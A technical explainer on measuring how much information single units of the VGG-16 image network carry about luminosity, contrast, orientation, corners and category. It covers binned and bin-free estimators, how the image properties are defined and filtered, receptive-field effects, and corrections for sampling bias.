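Finer bins and more images normally bring the estimate for a single property closer to a definite number, but this doesn't work for the whole image, because the information then equals the entropy of the activation, which depends on the bins. If a continuous activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20 bins give 4.3 bits, 1,000 bins give 10, and a million bins give 20. Each doubling of the number of bins adds another bit, without limit. With 1,500 images, the estimate stops growing at the 10.6 bits mentioned earlier, once every image has its own bin.

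This problem was central to a dispute about the information plane, a graph of how much information each whole layer carries about the input and about the correct output. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on a task with 4,096 possible inputs. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins. Information about the input rose early in training and then fell. They interpreted the fall as compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail, and thought it largely explained why such networks do well on new data.

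Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with rectifiers and 100 equal bins, and the information did not fall. They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies an input drawn from a bell-shaped distribution by a weight and applies tanh. When the weight is small, the activations lie close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out and the binned information rises. When it is very large, nearly all the activations are close to −1 or 1, in the two outermost bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. Different inputs still give different activations, though, so the unit has lost no information. With a rectifier, half the activations fall in the zero bin, but the other half keep spreading out as the weight grows, so the binned information keeps rising.

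In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that the curves flatten as the bins get smaller, until the estimate for the 4,096 inputs stays near 12 bits, the entropy of the input, throughout training. They concluded that the binned estimate measures how closely the activations for different inputs cluster together, which may be worth knowing but is not a loss of information.

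Chelombiev and colleagues used better bins, each filled equally, but some networks with rectifiers still showed compression and others did not, depending on their random starting weights. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the estimation problem by training networks whose activations could take only a limited set of values, so they could compute the information exactly. They found compression in the last hidden layer of the tanh networks, but in no other hidden layer of those networks and in none of the hidden layers of networks with rectifiers. So the choice of activation function can affect compression in networks of limited precision, although binning can also create a false difference between functions.

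Information about one property is usually finite because many different images give nearly the same activation. Photographs that a unit cannot tell apart may still differ in brightness. For category, Geiger points out that the number of classes is finite, so the information is too. Brightness and activation are both continuous, but if they have a smooth joint distribution, the binned estimate converges to the true value as the images become more numerous and the bins then shrink. For two bell-shaped variables with correlation $r$, that value is

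$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2)$$

The result is 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9, 2.8 bits for 0.99 and 4.5 bits for 0.999, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Before the rectifier, a first-layer unit with equal weights computes exactly the average brightness of its patch, so its information about brightness is infinite. Any finite estimate for such a unit is a result of the binning.

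### Estimators that do not use bins

The best-known alternative, from Kraskov and colleagues, replaces bins with distances between neighbouring data points. Each image becomes a point on a graph, with its feature value as the horizontal coordinate and the unit's activation as the vertical one. For each point, the researcher finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. The researcher then counts the other points that lie within that distance horizontally, $n_x$, and those that lie within it vertically, $n_y$. The estimate is

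$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_x + 1) + \psi(n_y + 1) \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over all points and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

With 1,500 images and $k = 3$, a point contributes about zero bits when $n_x$ and $n_y$ are both 61, and 2.0 bits when both are 30. The counts are lower when the variables are related, because points with similar feature values also have similar activations, so a small square can enclose three neighbours. In effect, the method uses small bins where data are plentiful and large ones where they are sparse.

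The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged zero for independent variables, but they could not prove this. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bias shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the two variables together. This makes measuring one unit at a time much easier than measuring many together. Using four times as many images roughly halves the bias for one activation and one property ($d = 2$), but reduces it by only about half a percent for 250 units and one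 property ($d = 251$).

Rectified activations violate the assumption, because many images share the value zero and the distance to the nearest neighbour can then be zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of interstellar gas clouds, warns that such duplicates can cause significant bias and suggests adding a little noise. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* describes a variant that changes $k$ for points whose neighbours lie at zero distance. Activations recorded before the rectifier mostly avoid this problem.

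Category labels require a different version, since no label is nearer to "dog" than another. Ross's method starts from one image and finds the $k$-th nearest activation among images of the same category. It then counts how many images of any category, $m$, lie within that distance. If $N_c$ is the number of images in the category, the image contributes

$$\psi(N) - \psi(N_c) + \psi(k) - \psi(m)$$

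Suppose there are ten categories of 150 images each, and $k = 3$. If the three nearest images all belong to the same category as the image being scored, $m$ is 3 and the contribution is about 3.3 bits, the full entropy of the label. If three images from other categories lie among them, $m$ is 6 and the contribution falls to 2.2 bits. In Ross's tests, this method was far more accurate than binning unless the researcher guessed the right bin size. But it needs more than $k$ images in each category, and 1,500 photographs are too few to include four from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

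*A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* describes a third method, which uses only the ranks of the data. The researcher ranks the activations and the feature values, replaces each rank with the corresponding value from a standard bell curve, and puts the correlation between the two new variables into the formula for bell-shaped variables above. Extreme activations don't distort the estimate because only their rank matters. The method, called a Gaussian copula, makes no assumption about the distribution of either variable, but it assumes a particular form of relationship between them. If the relationship has another form, the result is a lower bound on the information. This bound can be zero for a unit that responds equally to very dark and very bright patches. The method also suits edge direction poorly, because 1° and 179° are nearly the same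 direction but have ranks at opposite ends.

Kernel density estimators replace each data point with a small smooth bump and add the bumps to approximate the distributions. They assume the true distributions are smooth at the scale of the bumps, so bump width matters in much the same way as bin width. Chelombiev and colleagues scaled the width to the largest activation in each layer and obtained results very similar to those from their equally filled bins.

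Neural estimators, such as the one Mohamed Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, train a second network to tell real pairs of values from shuffled ones. The second network outputs a number $T(x,y)$ for each pair, and training raises the right-hand side of

$$I(X;Y) \geq \langle T \rangle_{\text{real}} - \ln \langle e^{T} \rangle_{\text{shuffled}}$$

where the brackets denote averages and the result is again in nats. The bound is close to the true information only if the second network is flexible enough and has enough data. If it memorises the sample, the estimate can exceed the true value. This approach is meant for variables with many dimensions, and Geiger's review lists two studies that used it on whole layers. For single units it is hard to justify, since a profile of VGG-16 would require training about 4,000 extra networks for each property, and each would deal with only two numbers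 per image.

Existing software implements many of these methods. *MINT*, a MATLAB toolbox from 2025, computes the information between neural responses and stimulus variables, along with the values expected by chance. *infomeasure*, a Python package from the same year, handles both discrete and continuous data. Users still have to choose the settings. For example, *Information-Theoretical Analysis of a Transformer-Based Generative AI Model* used the Kraskov method with a fairly high $k = 8$ because its data were sparse, whereas Ross recommends $k = 3$.

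Hukari and colleagues compared equally filled bins, the Kraskov method and kernel density estimation on simulated and recorded brain signals. They warn against directly comparing values from different estimators, so they compared how each method ranked pairs of signals by similarity. They computed a threshold for each method by replacing one signal with random noise 1,000 times. For a layer profile, this means using the same estimator and settings in every layer and checking whether another estimator ranks the layers in the same order.

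## Choosing and computing the image properties

Muratore and colleagues measured how much information single units carry about five image properties. They computed luminosity, contrast, orientation and corner from the pixels inside each unit's receptive field, so two units can have different values for the same photograph. The fifth property, category, is the label of the whole photograph.

### Luminosity and contrast

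Luminosity is the mean pixel value of the patch. Contrast is the mean response to the Sobel filter, a standard detector of changes in brightness. For changes from left to right, the filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter subtracts the pixels on the left from those on the right. If black is 0 and white is 1, the response is 0 in a uniform area and 4 beside a sharp vertical edge with black on the left. The same filter turned by 90° detects changes from top to bottom. The formula in Muratore and colleagues does not specify how to treat the response's sign, but averaging signed responses would be of little use because the positive and negative edges of a white bar on a black background, for example, would cancel. The usual solution is to combine the two filters' responses into the size of the gradient, $\sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}$, before averaging.

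Tafazoli and colleagues defined contrast differently in the rat study, as the standard deviation of luminance within the receptive field. The two definitions can give different results. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right has a standard deviation of 0.5 at any size. But the Sobel filter responds only in the two columns of pixels beside the edge, so its mean response is roughly 20 times lower in a patch 196 pixels wide than in one 10 pixels wide. In large patches, Sobel contrast mostly measures how densely edges and texture fill the scene. A fall in contrast information along VGG-16 therefore concerns a somewhat different property from a fall along the rat's visual areas.

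### Orientation and corners

A photograph of a brick wall has an obvious dominant orientation, but a photograph of gravel does not. Muratore and colleagues used Fourier analysis to find the orientation and to score how clear it is. The Fourier transform expresses a patch as a sum of gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The usual procedure has five steps:

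1. Convert the patch to greyscale, subtract its mean, and fade it out towards the borders. Without the fading, the straight borders of the patch can add spurious horizontal and vertical gratings.
2. Compute the Fourier transform $\hat{x}(\xi)$, which gives the strength of each grating. The vector $\xi$ specifies how closely spaced the stripes are and at what angle they lie.
3. Square the size of each value to obtain the grating's power, $|\hat{x}(\xi)|^2$.
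4. Add up the power of all gratings at the same angle, whatever their spacing.
5. Take the angle $\theta^\star$ with the highest total as the dominant orientation.

The method works because a sharp edge contains gratings of many spacings, all parallel to the edge, so their power adds up at one angle.

The patch also receives an orientation strength index, $\xi$ in the paper's notation but $s$ here to avoid confusion with the gratings. It lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for patches with at least one very sharp edge. Neuroscientists use a similar index for the tuning of neurons. Matteucci, Bellacosa Marotti and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Processing of Shape Information in Rat Lateral Extrastriate Cortex*, computed

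$$\text{OSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{ortho}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{ortho}}}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is a neuron's response to its preferred grating and $R_{\text{ortho}}$ its response to a grating at right angles to that one. With power in place of firing rate, the same formula can score a patch. If the power is 9 at the dominant angle and 1 at right angles to it, the index is 0.8. If the power is equal at all angles, it is 0.

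The corner variable is the pair of orientations with the two highest peaks in power. It has its own strength index, for which Muratore and colleagues cite the rat study by Matteucci and colleagues. That study measured whether a neuron's tuning curve has two peaks:

$$\text{BSI} = \frac{R_{\text{2nd peak}} - R_{\text{2nd trough}}}{R_{\text{1st peak}} - R_{\text{1st trough}}}$$

For a patch with peaks of 9 and 7 and two troughs of 1, the formula gives 6/8, or 0.75. The result approaches 1 when the peaks are equally high and 0 when there is only one. But the formula alone would also give 1 for an almost flat spectrum with two tiny, equal bumps. The corner index in Muratore and colleagues is negligible for patches without peaks, so their procedure must also account for how prominent the peaks are.

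A patch can have a high corner index without containing a corner. Matteucci and colleagues note that their index does not distinguish two peaks from three or more. Power also contains no information about position, so a vertical lamp post on one side of a patch and a horizontal kerb on the other can produce the same two peaks as a corner. Muratore and colleagues therefore call the pair of orientations a proxy for the corner.

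### Which units and images the filtering keeps

Every patch has a measured orientation, even a patch of gravel, where the value is meaningless, because some angle always has the highest power. To avoid such values, Muratore and colleagues averaged the orientation index over all 1,500 photographs for each of the 250 units in a layer and kept the 200 units with the highest averages. For each unit kept, they used only the 500 photographs with the highest index. They did the same for corners with the corner index, keeping 200 units and 400 photographs per unit.

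They also left the first two convolutional layers out of the orientation analysis, because the patches there are too small. The Fourier transform of a 3×3 patch contains gratings at only four angles, and that of a 5×5 patch at only eight. With four angles, the entropy of orientation cannot exceed 2 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for 20 equally likely bins. Patches in the third layer are 10 pixels wide and have at least 24 angles.

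Choosing 200 units out of 250 does not inflate the scores by favouring units tuned to orientation, because the index depends on the patch and not on the activation. Two units with different filters at the same position receive the same patches, so they have the same average index. The ranking therefore selects positions in the image where strong edges are common. It cannot distinguish between units in the fully connected layers, because every unit there depends on the whole photograph.

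The choice of photographs is more of a problem for comparisons between layers. The photographs chosen for the third layer tend to have a clean edge in one spot 10 pixels wide. Those chosen for the last convolutional layer tend to have one direction running through most of the scene, such as a seascape or a row of columns. Part of any difference between these layers may therefore come from the photographs.

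The cut-off is also relative, since it selects the best third of the photographs for each unit, however good that third is. If large patches seldom have one clear orientation, many photographs that pass in a deep layer will have an almost arbitrary dominant angle, and no unit could carry much information about it. Orientation information would then fall with depth even if the units remained equally sensitive to edges. Using the same minimum index for all layers would help test this, although the number of photographs that pass would differ between layers.

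Comparing a trained network with a random network at the same depth avoids most of these difficulties. The selection depends on the photographs and the positions of the units, not on the weights, so it works the same way for both networks. The gap between their scores in one layer is therefore stronger evidence about training than the change in either network's scores across layers.

### How luminosity changes its meaning with depth

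A unit in the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on nine pixel positions, while a unit in the last convolutional layer depends on most of the photograph. The table gives receptive-field widths calculated with the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. It compares them with the 224-pixel width of the training images in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks. The last column gives a rough estimate of the width that accounts for 95% of the influence in each direction.

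| Convolutional layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Share of the image area | Width with 95% of the influence (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02% | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2% | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.1% | 17 |
| 7 | 40 | 3.2% | 25 |
| 10 | 92 | 17% | 52 |
| 13 | 196 | 77% | 106 |

"Luminosity" thus means the brightness of a tiny patch of the image in layer 1 and the overall brightness of the scene in layer 13. A luminosity profile therefore tracks a quantity that changes from layer to layer, unlike a profile for a fixed variable.

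Suppose a researcher instead used a fixed variable, the brightness of the same single pixel in every layer, and a deep unit computed the average of 100 pixels that vary independently. The unit's correlation with any one of them would be 0.1, which corresponds to about 0.007 bits if the values are normally distributed. The unit would seem to have lost nearly all information about brightness, although its output is exactly the average brightness of its patch. Matching the variable to the receptive field avoids this problem, so the choice made by Muratore and colleagues is reasonable. But their luminosity profile only shows how well units encode brightness at their own scale, and does not measure how much of the brightness information in layer 1 survives.

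VGG-16 pads its feature maps with zeros so that the filters can be applied at the borders, and, as *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* explains, the receptive fields of units near the border include some of this padding. In the last convolutional layer, the receptive field lies entirely inside the photograph at only 4 of the 196 positions in the 14 × 14 grid. For a unit in the corner of the grid, less than a third of the field lies inside the photograph. The patches for units drawn at random from this layer therefore vary greatly in size, and the researcher has to decide whether to crop each patch or include the zeros. Including them would lower the luminosity of patches near the border and could give them an artificial straight edge.

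### Pixels that barely affect the unit

The last column of the table concerns the effective receptive field, the part of the theoretical field that noticeably influences the activation. However, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses this term for the entire area that can affect a unit, which is the theoretical field here.

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by how much the activation changes when the pixel changes slightly, that is, by a partial derivative. A central pixel can affect the unit through many paths, but a pixel in the corner of the field has only one. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with stride 1 and equal weights, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

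$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

in each direction. The width of this curve grows with $\sqrt{n}$, whereas the theoretical width grows in proportion to $n$. The effective field therefore occupies a shrinking fraction of the theoretical one as layers accumulate. The estimates in the table extend the same calculation to VGG-16, with each layer's contribution multiplied by the stride accumulated before it and with pooling treated as averaging.

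On these assumptions, about 90% of the influence on a unit in layer 13 comes from the central 30% of its receptive field. If pixels varied independently, a unit whose output exactly matched brightness weighted by this bell curve would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the unweighted average, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits of information. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the real correlation is much higher. But the mismatch grows with depth, which can make luminosity information appear to decline.

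Training also changes the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, to label the parts of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training. In a similar network for images 32 pixels wide, the theoretical field was wider than the image, but the effective field did not fill the image even after training. If training has the same effect in VGG-16, a trained unit and a random unit at the same depth have the same theoretical field but different effective fields. The equal-weight average may then suit one unit better than the other, so this problem, unlike the choice of photographs, can affect the comparison with a random network.

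A remedy is to weight each pixel by its measured influence, much as Tafazoli and colleagues weighted luminance by each neuron's sensitivity. In a network, the derivatives give these weights. Because the derivatives vary from image to image, the researcher would have to average their sizes over many images. However, if the trained and random networks had different pixel weights, their scores would no longer be about exactly the same variable.

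### When one property stands in for another

In photographs, the properties vary together, partly because of how they are defined. An entirely black or entirely white patch has no contrast, so contrast depends partly on luminosity. The corner variable includes the dominant orientation, so with the same images and bins a unit can never carry less information about the corner than about the orientation alone. Other connections come from what the photographs show. If most of the high-contrast patches in a set show tree trunks, a unit that responds to contrast will also carry information about orientation.

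Suppose that a set contains 100 patches:

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| High contrast | 40 | 10 |
| Low contrast | 10 | 40 |

A unit that is on for every high-contrast patch, whatever its orientation, carries 0.28 bits about orientation. Conditional mutual information removes this effect by holding contrast fixed, as the rat study did with luminance. With $O$ for orientation, $C$ for contrast and $Y$ for the activation,

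$$I(O;Y|C) = \sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{o,y} p(o,y|c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o,y|c)}{p(o|c)\,p(y|c)}$$

The result is zero for the contrast unit because it is always on for high-contrast patches and always off for low-contrast ones, so its state does not help to predict orientation within either group. The next table compares this unit with two that do respond to orientation. The last column shows the ordinary mutual information for a different set, in which all four combinations are equally common.

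| The unit is on for | Information about orientation (bits) | With contrast held fixed | In a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| all high-contrast patches | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| high-contrast vertical patches | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| all vertical patches | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Conditioning correctly clears the contrast unit of carrying orientation information of its own. But it also lowers the score of the perfect orientation unit from 1 bit to 0.72, because anyone who knows the contrast can already guess the orientation fairly well. The missing 0.28 bits could be credited to either property:

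$$I(O,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(O;Y|C) = I(O;Y) + I(C;Y|O)$$

For the perfect orientation unit, the first sum is 0.28 + 0.72 and the second is 1 + 0. Both are correct, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which property the unit responds to. Conditioning can also raise the score. In the balanced set, a unit that is on only for high-contrast vertical and low-contrast horizontal patches carries no information about orientation when the contrast is unknown, but 1 bit about it when the contrast is known.

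Muratore and colleagues report each property separately, so their contrast profile may contribute to their orientation profile. Conditioning on contrast would require many more images. With 20 bins for each variable, a separate 20 × 20 table for each level of contrast makes 8,000 cells. If the 500 photographs selected for orientation were spread evenly over the contrast levels, each table would contain 25. A single table of 1,500 photographs has 3.75 per cell, and matching that would require 30,000 selected photographs. Since the filter keeps one in three, the researcher would have to start with 90,000, which is more than the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

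Coarser bins are more practical. Five bins per variable make 125 cells, with an average of four of the existing 500 photographs in each. But contrast still varies within each bin, so a contrast unit may still appear to carry some information about orientation. Another option is to discard photographs until the properties are no longer related. In the set of 100 patches, keeping 10 of each combination would remove the relation completely but discard 60 patches.

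### Natural images and controlled stimuli

A researcher who generates the images can make the properties independent from the start. Matteucci and colleagues showed rats drifting gratings in 12 directions, each at three spacings and three speeds, and presented every grating 20 times. The gratings all had the same basic form, so a neuron that responded only to contrast would not have appeared to prefer one orientation. The team recorded 105 neurons in V1 and 104 in LL. Neurons in LL were less sharply tuned to orientation and more likely to respond to more than one orientation.

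They also tested 1,000 randomly chosen units from the first layer of each of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks, using 2,880 gratings that combined 30 spacings, 4 speeds and 24 directions. Their orientation and two-peak indices describe the shape of each tuning curve and do not measure information. But the same gratings would suit an information estimate well. The 24 drift directions correspond to 12 equally common orientations, so orientation has a known entropy of 3.6 bits, and researchers would not have to discard any patches for lack of a clear edge.

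Gratings have drawbacks too. A deep unit that responds to faces or wheels may hardly respond to stripes, and its responses to stripes may not predict its responses to photographs. Gratings also lack the many other features that interfere with orientation in real scenes, so a unit can carry far more information about the orientation of a grating than about that of an edge in a street. Muratore and colleagues chose photographs because earlier studies with gratings had left open how networks encode the edges and corners found in natural images. Matteucci and colleagues instead favour simple stimuli, arguing that results with visual objects depend on idiosyncratic choices of stimulus set, which makes studies hard to compare.

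The two approaches therefore measure different things, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. If orientation information falls with depth for both photographs and gratings, correlated contrast is an unlikely explanation. If it falls only for photographs, the units may still be tuned to orientation but respond to more of the other content in the scene. Researchers can also use intermediate methods, such as brightening or rotating a photograph while leaving the rest of its content alone, or changing one attribute of a face with an image generator.

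### Properties without a formula

No simple formula computes from the pixels whether a photograph shows a dog, so category information relies on labels supplied by people, in this case those of ImageNet. The label is the same variable in every layer, which avoids the main difficulty with luminosity. However, the part of the image that affects a unit still changes from layer to layer. A unit in the first layer may depend on nine pixels of sky in a photograph labeled "dog", and its low score then reflects which part of the image it covers as well as what it responds to. Labels for every pixel or region would make it possible to measure information about what is inside the receptive field, but ImageNet's category labels apply to whole photographs.

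Numbers such as brightness have a natural order, so a researcher can merge neighbouring bins without changing the question very much, but merging categories does change it. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which about 120 are breeds of dog. If all categories are equally common, a unit that is on for every dog and off for everything else carries about 0.53 bits. This is all of the uncertainty about "dog or not", but only about 5% of the 10 bits of uncertainty about the exact category. How good a detector the unit appears to be therefore depends on how fine the categories are.

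A yes/no label for a single breed is at the other extreme, with an entropy of just 0.011 bits. A random set of 1,500 photographs would contain only one or two examples of the breed, so a balanced set, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, gives a much better test of whether the unit distinguishes the breed from other images. But the entropy of the label is then 1 bit, and the score describes the unit's behaviour in the balanced set, where the breed is several hundred times more common than in ImageNet.

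## Errors from too few images

A limited sample almost always makes a unit look more informative than it is, because the plug-in estimate counts chance differences in the observed frequencies as information. This systematic error is called sampling bias.

Take a unit that has nothing to do with brightness. It is on for half of all bright patches and half of all dark ones, so its true information about brightness is zero. A researcher who presents only ten patches of each kind might get this result:

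| | Unit on | Unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Bright patches | 6 | 4 |
| Dark patches | 4 | 6 |

The plug-in estimate is 0.029 bits. It would be the same if chance had gone the other way, with the unit on for four bright patches and six dark ones. Because mutual information is never negative, chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. The estimate is zero only when the unit is on for equal numbers of bright and dark patches, which has a probability of 18%. The average estimate over all possible samples is about 0.04 bits.

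Averaging over the units of a layer therefore reduces the random scatter of the estimates but not their bias. In *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) make this point about neurons and add that the bias is often about as large as the information itself.

### The size of the bias

The bias of an information estimate comes from estimating the two entropies in $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$. A limited sample looks more uneven than the distribution it was drawn from, so the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low on average. For a variable with $K$ possible values and $N$ samples, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits.

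Let $R$ be the number of activation bins in which any image can fall. The estimate of $H(Y)$ is then too low by $(R-1)/(2N\ln 2)$. Now take only the $N_x$ images with the feature value $x$, and let $R_x$ be the number of activation bins in which such an image can fall. The entropy within this group is too low by $(R_x-1)/(2N_x\ln 2)$. The group has a weight of $N_x/N$ in the average, so $N_x$ cancels and the group contributes $(R_x-1)/(2N\ln 2)$. Adding the groups and subtracting the shortfall in $H(Y)$ gives

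$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sum_x (R_x - 1) - (R - 1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, the sum runs over all feature values, and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts the result to bits. If every feature value can occur with every activation bin, $R_x = R$ throughout. With $S$ feature values, the formula becomes

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

George Miller published this simpler form in 1955. Treves and Panzeri derived it again in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, as the first term of a series in powers of $1/N$. Panzeri and Treves (1996) gave the more general form in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*. They found the later terms of little use because these are either negligible or, in very small samples, so large that the series breaks down.

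For a 20 × 20 table, the numerator is 19 × 19, or 361. The bias is then about 0.17 bits with 1,500 images and 0.52 bits with 500, out of a maximum of 4.3. The formula slightly underestimates the bias at these sample sizes. If all 400 cells are equally likely, the exact average for an unrelated unit is 0.19 bits with 1,500 images and 0.61 with 500. Subtracting the first-order bias would leave an error of 0.01 bits with 1,500 images and 0.09 with 500.

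The formula depends on the distributions only through the number of possible cells and does not contain the true information, so it makes designs easy to compare. Ince and colleagues use it to explain a risk in studies of the neural code. A given number of spikes can arrive in many temporal patterns, so a measure based on spike timing needs more bins than one based on the count. An uncorrected comparison can therefore make timing look important when it is not.

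Measuring several units together causes the same problem. Two units with 20 bins each have 400 joint bins, and with 20 feature values and 1,500 images the formula gives a bias of 3.6 bits. Partial information decomposition, a newer method, splits the information in a group of units into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. According to *Finite sampling bias correction for discrete partial information decomposition* (2025), researchers who use the method on neural data have largely overlooked the bias.

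### The Panzeri-Treves correction

Muratore and colleagues corrected their estimates with the Panzeri-Treves method, which estimates the bias from the general formula and subtracts it. The hard part is finding $R_x$, because a bin may be empty either by chance or because no image with that feature value can ever fall there. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the plug-in estimate from the full table.
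2. For each feature value, count the activation bins that contain at least one image.
3. Try a possible value of $R_x$. Use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of each bin from the observed counts, on the assumption that $R_x$ bins are possible.
4. From these probabilities, calculate how many bins $N_x$ images would occupy on average.
5. Adjust $R_x$ until this expected number matches the number counted in step 2.
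6. Estimate $R$ in the same way from all images together.
7. Put the results into the formula and subtract the bias from the plug-in estimate.

For example, suppose 25 photographs share an orientation bin and their activations fall into 14 bins. If all possible activation bins were equally likely, 25 photographs would fill about 14 of 19 possible bins, so the best estimate of $R_x$ would be 19. The actual procedure uses the same principle but allows for unequal probabilities.

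Simply counting occupied bins can make the bias correction badly wrong. In a table with 20 orientation bins of 25 photographs each, a unit with evenly spread activations that are unrelated to orientation occupies about 14.5 activation bins per orientation. Using these counts directly gives a correction of 0.36 bits, but the actual bias is 0.61 bits.

Assuming that every bin is possible can instead make the correction too large. Suppose a unit follows brightness so closely that each of 20 brightness levels can produce only 5 of its 20 activation bins. The numerator is then 20 × 4 − 19, or 61, and with 1,500 images the bias is only 0.03 bits. A correction that assumed a fully occupied table would subtract 0.17 bits. The bias can even be slightly negative. If each brightness level produces exactly one activation bin, the information equals the entropy of the activation, which the plug-in method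 underestimates.

Panzeri and Treves tested their method on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, where many combinations of stimulus and response were practically impossible. Reducing the bias to a few per cent of the information took about 256 trials per stimulus without a correction and about 16 with the Bayesian count. The two simpler counts were not much better than no correction.

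These results led to the rule of thumb that the correction works reasonably well when there are at least as many trials per stimulus as response bins. For a network, this means at least as many images per feature value as activation bins. Below that level, there is too little data for the correction to help.

### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can also estimate the bias by pairing a unit's activations with the feature values at random and computing the information again. The random pairing makes the true information zero, so any information still measured is bias. Averaging over many shuffles gives a stable value, which the researcher subtracts from the original estimate.

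This method can overestimate the bias because shuffling fills cells that were impossible in the real data. For the unit that follows brightness closely, the shuffled estimate is nearly 0.2 bits, although the bias in the original estimate is only 0.03 bits. Panzeri and Treves therefore accept the subtraction only for mutual information, with simply binned responses, and only if every combination of stimulus and response is possible. If the data are also smoothed by an amount that depends on the responses to each stimulus, shuffling can change that amount and underestimate the bias instead.

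Shuffling is more dependable as a test of whether a unit carries any information. If the original estimate exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ince and colleagues advise against any bias correction for this test, because corrections add random variation and make the test less sensitive. However, they consider a correction essential when comparing amounts of information between experiments.

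### Extrapolation and Bayesian estimation

Quadratic extrapolation uses the way the estimate changes with sample size. It assumes that

$$\hat{I}_N = I + \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{N^2}$$

where $\hat{I}_N$ is the plug-in estimate from $N$ images, $I$ is the true information for the chosen bins, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown constants. The researcher computes the estimate from all the images, from two halves and from four quarters, which takes seven calculations. After averaging the halves and the quarters, there are three equations with three unknowns, and their solution is

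$$I = \frac{8\hat{I}_N - 6\hat{I}_{N/2} + \hat{I}_{N/4}}{3}$$

This method doesn't require counting the possible bins, but the quarters still have to be large enough for the equation to hold. With 1,500 images and a 20 × 20 table, each quarter has 375 images for 400 cells. For an unrelated unit with evenly filled cells, the estimates from the full set, halves and quarters average 0.187, 0.403 and 0.801 bits. The formula then gives −0.04 bits, which is much closer to the true value of zero than the uncorrected 0.187, but slightly further from it than the result of subtracting the first-order bias.

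The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator, from 2002, addresses a different problem, the influence of the prior that a Bayesian estimate requires. A prior is an assumption about which probability distributions are plausible before any data arrive. Treating all distributions over 400 cells as equally plausible almost fixes the entropy estimate in advance, because nearly all of them have an entropy close to 8.0 bits. Ilya Nemenman, Fariel Shafee and William Bialek instead combined many priors so that all values of the entropy are about equally plausible at the start. The data then determine how much weight each prior receives.

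Their estimator does not require every possible response to occur many times. It is harder to program than the other corrections, but Ince and colleagues report that it is often considerably more accurate. However, it estimates entropies, and the information is usually a small difference between two large entropies. An error of a few per cent in each entropy can therefore cause a large percentage error in the information, so Ince and colleagues recommend testing corrections on the information itself.

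### How the corrections compare

Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared four general corrections and a shuffling procedure different from the one above. They recommended combining the shuffling procedure with any of the four. The combination was unbiased even when the number of trials per stimulus only equaled the number of possible responses, and its random error was acceptable.

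Ince and colleagues describe a simulation of eight neurons that each either fired or stayed silent, which makes 256 possible responses. The firing probabilities came from recordings of rat neurons during 13 kinds of whisker vibration. Without a correction, the bias became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus. All the corrections improved on the plug-in estimate, and the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator did especially well. With the shuffling procedure added, about 256 trials per stimulus were enough for accurate results. The choice of correction then hardly mattered, and the quick Panzeri-Treves method was the best overall.

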